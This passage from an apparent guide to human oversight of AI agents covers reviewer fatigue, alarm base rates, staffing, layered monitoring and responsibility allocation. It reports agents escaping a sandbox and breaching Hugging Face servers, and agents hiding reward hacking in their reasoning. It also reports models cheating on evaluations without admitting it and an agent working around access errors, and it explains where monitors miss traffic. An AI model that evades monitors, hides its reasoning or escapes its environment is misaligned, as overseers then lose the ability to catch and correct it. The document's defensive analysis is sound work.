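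Checking everything is not a realistic alternative. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts in computer science and psychology to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they worked out where the system was weak or focused on borderline grades.

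Asking people how well they work with AI is a poor substitute for testing them. The AI Frontiers article mentions a July 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which developers with AI tools took 19% longer but believed they had been 20% faster. The slowdown is probably out of date because coding agents have improved so much since then, but the developers' misjudgment is still a reason for a company to test whether its engineers can spot a bad request rather than ask them.

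### Measured skill loss

Direct evidence that professionals lose skills after using AI is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review from October 2026, found only one study that measured this loss directly. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to point out growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

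Before AI assistance was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found at least one in 145 of 648 colonoscopies performed without AI (22.4%). Adenomas were therefore detected in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 16 to 105).

The study did not assign doctors at random, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal effect could explain some of the fall. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out, an attention problem that might be easier to reverse. Either problem would have the same effect on a patient whose doctor works without AI that day.

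The doctors still handled the instrument and looked at the screen themselves. The engineer on call is much further from the work because she no longer rebuilds anything by hand. If the shop relies on her to take over after a stop, it should not assume she can still do what she could a year ago.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues draw on these findings to argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer." Reliable oversight requires attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the subject, and they argue that extended use of AI weakens all three. Developers mostly judge agents by speed, accuracy and completed tasks, so they have little reason to protect the overseer's abilities.

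They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If a tired person approves a confident, easily skimmed plan without checking it, the developer counts the approval as a success. Training then favours such plans, which make later reviewers even less careful. This happens, even if no developer intends it, whenever approval stops being a good measure of whether somebody examined the action.

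The argument is worth taking seriously, but some parts have better evidence than others. The nursing trial shows that misleading advice can immediately and severely impair people's judgement, and the Polish study is an early sign of a lasting decline. Neither study measured people who only supervise. The feedback loop is plausible, but nobody has yet demonstrated all of it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue against the view that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, they say, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. They add that capabilities are changing too fast for people to adjust, and cite signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The distinction between judging and authorising is a good one. The brain data are weaker support,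 since connectivity during essay writing doesn't measure whether someone will catch a dangerous command.

Some argue that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. Others partly agree, but object that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no display can make up for a reviewer's exhaustion or ignorance of the subject. The nurses' highlighted data support this objection, but better tools can also supply independent evidence, such as the newest order times.

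They reply to the last view, that better-aligned systems will make human oversight unnecessary, by arguing that it depends on progress nobody has demonstrated and that different users want conflicting things from the same system. Better alignment also would not have corrected the shop's inventory.

They propose changes to both the software and the reviewer's job. For example, a reviewer could record her own decision before seeing the agent's, and her organisation could make sure she doesn't personally benefit from approving. They admit that users may dislike tools that make them think harder.

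### When nearly every alarm is false

An alert and skilled reviewer can still fail if almost everything she sees is harmless. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions:

- 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 4,995 of them.

Of the 5,085 alarms, only 90 are real, or about 1.8%. At two minutes per alarm, a reviewer would work for nearly two hours to find each one. If she dismissed every alarm unread, her accuracy would look excellent, at 98%, even though she would catch none of the real ones.

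Catching every harmful action would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, because only 100 of 5,095 alarms (2%) would be real. Reducing false alarms would raise it much more. With the error rates Anthropic reported for its two-step check of coding agents (17% missed, 0.4% falsely flagged), about 17% of alarms would be real, but the monitor would miss 17 harmful actions instead of ten.

### How many reviewers a company needs

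A company that runs 200 agents, each sending three requests an hour, must answer 600 requests an hour. At two minutes each, that is 1,200 minutes of work each hour, which takes 20 reviewers working full time. Covering 20 posts day and night takes 3,360 hours a week, or 84 people on 40-hour contracts, before allowing for holidays and illness.

Twenty is also too few, because requests don't arrive evenly and reviewers with no spare time can never clear a backlog. If requests arrive at random, a standard formula for call centres (Erlang C) gives an average wait of about 90 seconds with 21 reviewers and nine seconds with 24. Each of the 24 would be idle a sixth of the time. A manager looking for savings might well cut the extra posts without realising that the idle time keeps the queue short.

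The formula assumes that agents ask for help independently of each other, which is false when something changes for all of them at once. If a network fault made all 200 agents ask in the same minute, 24 reviewers would need about 17 minutes to answer at the usual speed. If the problem were unfamiliar, each request might take ten minutes, and the last agent would wait almost an hour and a half. Those 200 requests would add less than 0.05% to the month's total of 432,000, so nobody could see the danger in the monthly average.

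### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had a surge of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected up to 130,000 customers and describes videos of taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

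Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before they go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requests for confirmation came close together that a backlog formed. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

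Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution early in its service. The rule had worked in smaller outages but became a bottleneck in a much larger one. Waymo did not publish the number of requests, the number of staff or the length of the delays, so outsiders can't tell how many more people it would have needed.

Hiring more people might have been the wrong remedy anyway, because many of the requests had a common cause. A person who knew that the power was out across a district could have told every car there at once. Waymo began doing something similar by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they would cross intersections more decisively. This reduces the human role in each crossing, which seems justified given how many dark signals the cars had already handled. However, the outage information is another record that somebody has to keep current.

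Other decisions that day concerned the whole fleet. Waymo paused the service in the area, directed cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some taxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move the cars in a particular order. A reviewer who sees one car's request at a time can't work out that order.

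Supervisors at a company with 200 server agents likewise need a control that pauses or corrects a whole group of agents, and each agent needs something safe to do while it waits. Waiting is usually harmless for a server agent, but a taxi that stops in a junction to wait for advice causes harm immediately.

### A test for the engineer on call

The online shop can test its approval step without risking any orders. It should first write down what counts as a pass, for example: "When a request would wipe a machine with live orders, the engineer on call refuses it at least nine times in ten, within ten minutes, at any hour."

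1. **Prepare cases in which the agent is right, partly right and wrong.** In their AI Frontiers article, Morey, Rayo and Woods advise testing people and AI together and looking at these cases separately, since an average can hide a rare disaster. Correct requests belong in the test too, because an engineer who refuses everything would otherwise get full marks.
2. **Plant some of the faults in ordinary work.** Mitchell and colleagues recommend such planted errors, which they call canaries. The company should tell staff that it does this, but not when. The storage system must block a planted wipe even if the engineer approves it.
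3. **Measure the time to detect the fault.** The clock starts when the evidence becomes available and stops when the engineer refuses the request or halts the agent.
4. **Measure the time to regain control.** This clock runs until the shop can safely take orders again. The Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off MCAS but could not raise the nose, so pressing a stop button is not enough for a pass.

When an engineer discovers a fault during a run, the time to detect it plus the time to halt the agent must be shorter than the time before lasting damage. If a wipe becomes irreversible after five minutes, an engineer who takes three minutes to notice it and three more to log in and stop it will be too late to save the orders. The company should use its slow results for this comparison, including those from the middle of the night, rather than the average.

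The company also needs to plant more faults than it might expect. An engineer who catches 18 of 20 has a measured detection rate of 90%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Planting faults more often than they really occur gives a larger sample sooner, but it will probably also make engineers more alert than usual, so the company should treat the result as optimistic. The faults should also vary, because engineers who always get the same swapped database will learn to check only for that.

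A failed test is useful only if the company finds out why the person failed.

| What happened in the test | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer could not have seen the fault | Missing information | Put independent evidence in the request, such as the newest order times |
| The evidence was on the screen, but she did not look | Fading attention or weak automation bias | Send fewer requests, and have her enter the newest order time herself |
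| She saw the evidence and approved anyway | Strong automation bias, or trouble for anyone who refuses | Record her decision before showing the agent's, and protect people who refuse |
| She refused, but too late | A long queue or too little time | Make the agent wait, add reviewers or run fewer agents |
| She stopped the agent but could not restore service | Lost skill | Schedule regular rebuilds by hand on a test machine |

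Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well on the measure instead of serving its purpose. If the results affect pay, engineers have a reason to warn each other about planted faults. The company should use the results to fix problems with the job, and give a reviewer who misses several faults a break or more training.

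Until the engineers pass, the shop shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard. The agent can go on rebuilding standbys whose contents the storage system keeps for 30 days, but it should lose its permission to wipe anything else. If the engineers still fail after the shop has changed the request, the workload and the training, the shop needs a different safeguard, such as an automatic check or a permanent ban on irreversible wipes.

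## Deciding how much monitoring other AI systems can do

If the engineers on call keep missing planted faults, the online shop could have a second AI system check the first. Large AI developers already do this with their own agents. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls it typical for one frontier agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and its written reasoning, the text a model produces while it works through a task.

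Developers use AI systems to monitor other AI systems mainly because agents produce more work than people can read. At OpenAI's research organisation, agents were already working about three days for every day a person worked. Automated monitors may also be better than people at the job, as Anthropic's automated check was at stopping visibly dangerous commands.

### How the layers fit together

Layered monitoring starts with the check that uses the fewest resources. An automatic filter examines every action, an AI reviewer examines what the filter flags, and a person examines what the reviewer escalates. People also audit a sample of the actions that raised no alarm, because otherwise they would learn only about faults that the automated checks can already find.

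Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day. If the filter flags 5% of them, the reviewer receives 5,000. If the reviewer escalates 1% of those, a person receives 50, which take about one working day at ten minutes each. Reading all 100,000 at two minutes each would take more than 400 people a full working day.

### OpenAI's monitoring system

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a system of this kind. It looks for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the company intends, such as deception or unauthorised action. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explain its four layers:

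- **Activation probes** are simple classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, at the price of false alarms. It also sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag.
- **An AI reviewer** reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools, with the same context the agent had when it acted.
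- **An investigative agent** can read the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for incidents that need a response, another for behaviour worth studying.
- **An automated investigation**, used for sensitive work, compares the transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation before it alerts a person.

Some traffic skips the probes and goes straight to the AI reviewer, including the internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

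High-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. During a training run in September, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

That speed depends on someone being on duty. Diario TI reports that, because of false alarms, OpenAI pages people around the clock only for alerts from frontier training. Most other alerts page people only during working hours, and the company has switched off paging for internal Codex traffic. Under the working-hours rule, an alert about db-2 on Tuesday night would have waited until Wednesday morning.

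Customers also get less human review than OpenAI's own staff do. When the system monitors outside use of the most capable models, it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers. It can pause a conversation, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. A shop that buys its agent from a developer should therefore assume that it has to provide human review itself.

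### What a low number of alerts can mean

OpenAI's October account gives no detection rates, but IT Brief UK reported some volumes for an earlier version of the system in March 2026. That version had monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's steps on a task) and sent people about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or at most one per 10,000 trajectories. It sent none of the highest severity.

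A company could get such a figure because its agents rarely misbehave, because its monitors miss most misbehaviour, or because it had no monitors running where the misbehaviour happened. In July, agents running an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on those evaluations. When it later replayed the recorded behaviour through a strengthened monitoring system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. The replay is good evidence that the monitors can recognise this incident, but weaker evidence that they would recognise a new one, since OpenAI improved the system with this incident in mind.

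A monitoring system can also miss traffic while it is running. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI put the unmonitored share of its traffic in March at less than 0.1%. This summer METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the version of the monitoring system in use until 21 July. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored between May and July might have escaped review, because the system wasn't checking the moments when an agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. The two figures cover different periods and may count traffic differently, but the larger one came from outsiders looking for gaps. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems they found.

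### When a second monitor helps

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of faults, and either one can raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of faults. If they both miss the same faults, the pair still misses 10%.

Most real pairs will fall in between. Suppose 5% of all faults come from one outdated record that every monitor relies on, so no monitor can catch them. Each monitor also misses some of the other faults, independently of the other monitors, bringing its miss rate to 10% of all faults. The table shows the share of faults that all the monitors miss.

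| Monitors | Errors independent | Half of each monitor's misses come from the shared record | All misses come from the shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

In the middle column, adding a third monitor achieves almost nothing, and adding a tenth would achieve even less. To improve on this, the company would have to correct the record or add a check that doesn't use it.

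The 1% also depends on both monitors examining everything. In a layered system, the second monitor usually examines only what the first has flagged, so a fault reaches a person only if both flag it. Two independent layers that each catch 90% of the faults they examine pass on 81% of all faults and miss 19%. Layering therefore saves work but catches fewer faults, which is why OpenAI tunes its first layer to over-report. Two monitors that both examine everything catch more faults but also raise more false alarms.

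The server agent's mistake would probably have passed through a system like OpenAI's. The agent was trying to do its job, with permission, so there would have been no deception for the probes to detect. An AI reviewer with the same context as the agent would have read the same inventory line and found the rebuild reasonable. The network logs would have shown orders arriving at db-2, but the system checks them only after an earlier layer has flagged something. OpenAI did not build its system to catch outdated inventories, so a company that adopts the same design for its servers would still need the order-time script.

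### How similar the errors of different models are

Measurements so far suggest that using monitors from different developers does not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would produce a match only a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

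*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. It also found that models grading other models' answers favoured those from models similar to themselves. A monitor might likewise be too lenient with an agent whose work resembles its own.

Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and answering exam questions is different from monitoring an agent. The 60% also measures how often two wrong answers match, whereas a company needs to know how often the second monitor misses a fault that the first has missed. The company can measure this by planting 1,000 faults. If the first monitor misses 100 of them, an independent second monitor with the same miss rate would miss about ten of those 100. If the second monitor instead misses 60 of the 100, the pair misses 6% of all the planted faults.

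The result can change which monitor the company should buy. A second monitor that misses 20% of faults, but independently of the first, leaves the pair missing only 2%, so it is the better purchase even though it looks worse on its own. Some of the planted faults have to involve outdated records, or the test will overstate the monitors' independence.

Rayo and colleagues found that in aviation, connections between systems can turn supposedly independent backups into a single point of failure. Similarly, two excellent models from rival companies would both approve the rebuild of db-2 if both read the same inventory, so where a monitor gets its information matters more than who developed it.

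### Relying on written reasoning

Much AI monitoring depends on agents writing down what they are doing and why. In an example from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

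Training can damage this source of evidence. If a model earns less reward when its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents keep collecting reward by improper means while hiding this in their reasoning.

OpenAI keeps monitoring separate from reward. When a monitor flags a training sample, the company keeps the sample in training and leaves its reward unchanged, to avoid teaching the model to hide what it did. As a result, training continues to reward some bad behaviour, at least until people change the task or the grading. This is still probably the better choice for anyone who relies on the monitor later, because a monitor is of little use once training against it has taught the model to hide bad behaviour.

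Models are also becoming less dependent on writing down their reasoning. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight was likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

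凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

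The change has been quick. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a March 2026 study in which researchers told 13 models to alter their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. The two sets of tests differ, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a company that chose its monitoring method in March has reason to test it again.

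A model can leave gaps in its written reasoning without trying to hide anything. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated in some of them, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some wrote hardly any reasoning at the step where they cheated. When researchers asked them afterwards, the models admitted cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI does not think they were trying to deceive anyone. It now combines an AI monitor with manual review.

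These problems are a reason to collect evidence that the agent doesn't write, not to hand the reading back to people, who would have the same incomplete text and less time. Written reasoning can still help if it states the premise, "db-2 is a standby", because a separate check can then test it. The shop can require the agent to list such premises in a fixed field of every request, so that the check doesn't depend on how much reasoning the model writes.

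### Auditing what raised no alarm

An AI reviewer checks OpenAI's random 5% sample. This is a sensible way to check the probes, but it can't reveal faults that the reviewer also misses. It also works much better for repeated faults than for single ones. If an agent makes the same mistake in 20 actions, each sampled independently at 5%, the chance that at least one is reviewed is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), compared with 5% for a single mistaken wipe.

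People can audit far fewer actions than AI monitors can. If an auditor reads 300 randomly chosen actions and finds no faults, the true fault rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of actions read. At 100,000 actions a day, that would allow 1,000 undetected faults. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, auditors would have to read 30,000 actions without finding a fault, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each.

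Human audits therefore work best when the company chooses most of the cases deliberately and only some at random. The shop's agent wipes few disks, so a person could review every wipe. She could also review actions taken in the week after a database move, and cases where two monitors disagreed. Some cases should still be random because the company chooses the others based on what it already suspects.

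The auditor also has to look at the database or ask the engineers what they changed that week, instead of relying on the inventory.

### What remains for people

Under this arrangement, people keep four functions: choosing what counts as a fault, auditing cases that raised no alarm, supplying information missing from the shared data, and deciding how to respond to a finding. There are serious arguments for automating parts of each.

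AI systems can already find kinds of faults that nobody had listed, and a person with a checklist would be unlikely to think of every case. OpenAI researchers describe a method in which models read conversations and infer from users' reactions that something went wrong, sometimes when the users hadn't noticed it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that repeatedly change a task to find ways a model might misbehave. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

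Finding strange behaviour is easier to delegate than deciding whether it is wrong. The shop's legal duties and how much risk its managers will accept determine whether its agent may delete a spare copy of the orders during a court case. An AI system could set out the options, but the managers have to answer for the choice. They can make that choice once by setting a rule for the monitors to apply.

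Auditing can also be largely automated, as long as people keep checking the auditor. If an AI auditor reviews 30,000 actions and a person reviews 300 of them, the company gets a large sample and a measure of how often the two disagree. That measure is useful only if the person judges each case before seeing the AI's verdict.

Some responses to alerts should happen without waiting for a person. Certain critical alerts at OpenAI already pause the work automatically, and the company is developing a safeguard that pauses it if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Automatic pausing suits actions that are safe to interrupt, because an unnecessary pause does little harm and the alternative is to leave the agent running while people sleep.

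Deciding what to change after an incident is harder to automate. IT Brief UK describes an OpenAI agent that met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. OpenAI concluded that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made such incidents rarer but didn't end them. An AI investigator might have traced the cause just as well, but somebody at the company still had to decide whether the remaining rate was acceptable.

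Supplying monitors with new information looks like the easiest function to automate. Much of what people know is already written down, so a company should connect its monitors to work tickets, staff messages and server settings. An agent could even have asked the engineers each evening whether anyone had moved a database. But the engineer who moved the orders would still have had to answer, and until he did, another monitor reading the same files would have had no more information than the first.

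## Assigning authority and revising the division over time

Nobody at the online shop was responsible for telling the agent about a database move. *Models for responsibility assignment* lists six weaknesses that can leave a duty undone, and the first is a critical task assigned to nobody. The engineer who moved the orders may have assumed that somebody else kept the inventory. To prevent this, a company has to record a role for every oversight function and check that the person in that role has the means to perform it.

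### Five kinds of holder

| Holder | Functions for the server agent | What this holder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, the firm that sells the agent | Building the pause and stop controls; fixing faults in the agent itself | Failure reports from customers |
| Deploying organisation, here the shop's managers | Setting the goal and the limits; repairing harm; changing the arrangement; answering for results | Power to withdraw the agent's credentials |
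| Operator, the engineer on call | Approving or refusing a wipe; stopping the agent; taking over | Live order times, a working pause control and recent practice |
| User, anyone who gives the agent jobs or changes the servers it maintains | Supplying facts, such as a database move | A quick way to correct the inventory |
| Outside body, such as a court, regulator or auditor | Hearing complaints; checking the shop's account of an incident | Logs that the shop cannot alter |

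A script can check assumptions and an automated monitor can watch commands, but each needs an owner on the shop's staff who will hear about changes such as a new order system.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of priorities for AI safety research, has a companion report on AI agents that divides duties in a similar way. Developers build the controls for pausing and stopping an agent and put them where the agent can't tamper with them. Deploying organisations decide how serious an anomaly must be before someone uses those controls. Whoever runs the environment the agent works in has to halt the agent and reverse the damage. If the shop rents its servers, that duty could fall on the shop, the hosting company or both, so their contract should state who restores a wiped disk.

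### Matching responsibility to power

Listing someone as responsible for a function doesn't give them the power to perform it. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, argue that each member of a team of people and machines must be able to perform each of its assigned functions individually and all of them together, including the coordination that dividing the work creates.

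In 1985, David Woods identified a trap in which a machine has the authority to act while a person remains accountable for the outcome. If the person can't judge whether the machine is right, she has no sound basis for deciding how far to trust it. Investigators will call it human error if she trusts it too much or too little, although the designer put her in that position. Feigh and Pritchett add that designers often hold machines to a lower standard than human colleagues, asking only whether the machine can do the task in expected conditions and not who will answer for the result.

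Researchers on HAVEit, a European project on highly automated driving, expressed the principle as an ordering:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be held responsible only for what they have authority over, and they should have authority only over what they have the skill, time and tools to control. On Tuesday night, the engineer on call and the agent both had authority over more than they were able to control.

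The researchers knowingly broke their own rule in one case. In an emergency too fast for the driver to handle, their car could take control, but the driver kept the power to take back control even though she was in no condition to use that power well. The law at the time required that drivers always be able to override the car.

Delegating a task to a machine always separates doing it from answering for it, since nobody can hold a machine accountable. In *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015) accept such mismatches and measure their effects. They use "authority" more narrowly, to mean the duty to carry out a task. They simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport and combined five ways of dividing authority between pilots and controllers with five ways of dividing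 responsibility. Whenever one party acted and another was responsible, the program gave the responsible party a monitoring task.

Across the 25 combinations, the total demand on each party depended more on what it was responsible for than on what it did. The simulated people never made mistakes, and the program generated monitoring work according to a rule, so the result illustrates a way to count work more than it shows how real controllers behave. It's still useful because the usual estimates of time saved leave out checking. Suppose the shop's agent takes over 40 rebuilds a month that each took an engineer 30 minutes. The shop appears to save 20 hours, but it saves only 16 if whoever is responsible for the rebuilds needs six minutes to check each one, and nothing if checking properly takes 30 minutes.

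*Measuring human-automation function allocation* lists these mismatches among eight problems that designers can measure in simulations or real operations. A small company may need only a checklist. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says a person should be held responsible for an agent's action only if she has the authority to halt it, access to the relevant state, tools to change that state, and time to intervene. The engineer on call lacked access to the relevant state.

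When a person lacks one of the four, the company can move the responsibility to a role that already has the controls, or give her what is missing, such as the order times. Leaving her name on the form and changing nothing else is easiest, and probably common.

### Control that responds to reasons

Matching power to responsibility doesn't guarantee that the system does what anyone wants. Campaigners and diplomats debating autonomous weapons adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" for a more demanding standard, but they lacked a detailed account of what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

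A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Suppose you see a tennis player win the Wimbledon final on television, unaware that rain has stopped play and the broadcaster is showing last year's final between the same two players. After you switch off, play resumes and he wins. Your belief that he won was true and well grounded, but you didn't know it, because you would have believed the same if he had lost.

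The server agent was in this position long before Tuesday. While db-2 was a standby, the agent correctly treated it as one, based on a record that was accurate at the time. But if the orders had moved to db-2 without anyone updating the inventory, the agent would still have treated it as a standby. The fault existed throughout the months of clean rebuilds, and a designer could have found it by asking what the agent would do if db-2 were live.

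Tracking also depends on which reasons the designer considers. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can track nearby reasons perfectly but fail to track more distant ones. The agent responded to the instruction to clear a full disk, but not to the shop's reason for having databases, which is to keep its orders.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be able to understand that others may justifiably blame her for those effects. She need not be present when something goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare her to a drunk driver, who is responsible for a crash even if he was incapable of driving safely at the time, because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive.

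They derive two duties from this. Operators have to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have to make that check reasonably easy. A pilot who could have inspected his collision-avoidance system but didn't may be responsible for what follows. If the manufacturer made the inspection impossible, responsibility goes back to the manufacturer.

### Where the principles disagree

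An arrangement can satisfy some of these principles and fail others. Suppose a manager understands the agent, can switch it off and agrees to answer for every wipe. His responsibility matches his authority, and the wipes are traceable to him, but the agent still fails the tracking condition if it relies on an inventory that nobody updates. Now suppose a script blocks every wipe of a live database, but its author has left the company and nobody else knows how it works. The arrangement tracks the relevant fact, at least until the order system changes, but nobody can answer for it.

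Requiring power at the moment of harm can also conflict with tracing responsibility back to earlier decisions. The manager who allowed the agent to wipe disks was presumably asleep on Tuesday night and could not have stopped it. If responsibility requires power at the moment of harm, he is excused and the engineer on call is not. Under tracing, he is responsible instead, because his decision put her in that position. I think tracing gives the better answer here, and the conflict mostly disappears if the company treats each function separately. The manager had full power over the limits when he set them, so he answers for them. The engineer answers for failing to refuse a bad request only if she could have recognised it as bad.

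Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals, and that people may disagree about whose reasons it should track. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that the aim should be to build systems with a morally acceptable level of risk, rather than to find someone to blame. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of responsibility gap: after an accident, there may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain it, or nobody who was in a position to prevent it. The shop could close the first two gaps by naming a manager, but only better information or a better limit would have closed the third.

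A company can check whether its staff agree on who controls what by asking them separately. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends interviews about tracking and tracing, a method researchers had used with 103 drivers of Tesla's automated features, and treats inconsistent answers as evidence of a problem. The shop could ask the manager, the engineer on call and the engineer who moved the orders what would make the agent refuse to wipe db-2. If one of them says "the engineer would catch it" and the engineer says "the inventory would show it", the shop has found a gap in its oversight without losing any orders.

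### The moral crumple zone at Three Mile Island

Companies that skip such checks often discover the mismatch after an accident, when blame falls on the person nearest the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

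One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At four in the morning, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's primary cooling system. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened to release pressure, both as designed, but the valve then jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes should have supplied more water, but somebody had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

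The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level in the steam generator and had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they wrongly believed there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission found systemic problems, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe and kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

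Elish argues that the operators were responsible for saving the plant but lacked the information to do it, while the people who designed the control room and set the maintenance routine received less blame. She doesn't deny that the operators made things worse. She chose well-known accidents to illustrate this pattern of blame, so we can't tell from her cases how common it is.

The idea could also become an excuse for carelessness. A fair test is whether another competent person with the same information, time and controls would have acted differently. If the engineer on call had seen a new order arrive on db-2 a minute earlier and approved the wipe anyway, it would be reasonable to blame her. Most engineers would have approved it with only the inventory's description to go on. Amazon called its March incident user error. The same test should apply there, but the public account leaves out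 what the engineer could have checked.

### Who may change the division during operation

Even a well-matched division of authority may become unsuitable during a single night. A company that uses dynamic allocation has to decide beforehand what can trigger a shift in authority.

| Trigger | Example at the shop | Who may use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's decision | An engineer pauses all rebuilds because she has heard about a move | Anyone on the engineering staff | She has to notice the problem |
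| Workload or performance | The agent handles simple alerts while the engineer deals with an outage | The engineer, or software under a rule that a manager has approved | The agent gains authority on an unusual night, when its information may be least reliable |
| An event | Moving a database suspends the agent's permission to wipe disks | A script that watches the settings, or the person who makes the change | It covers only events that somebody listed |

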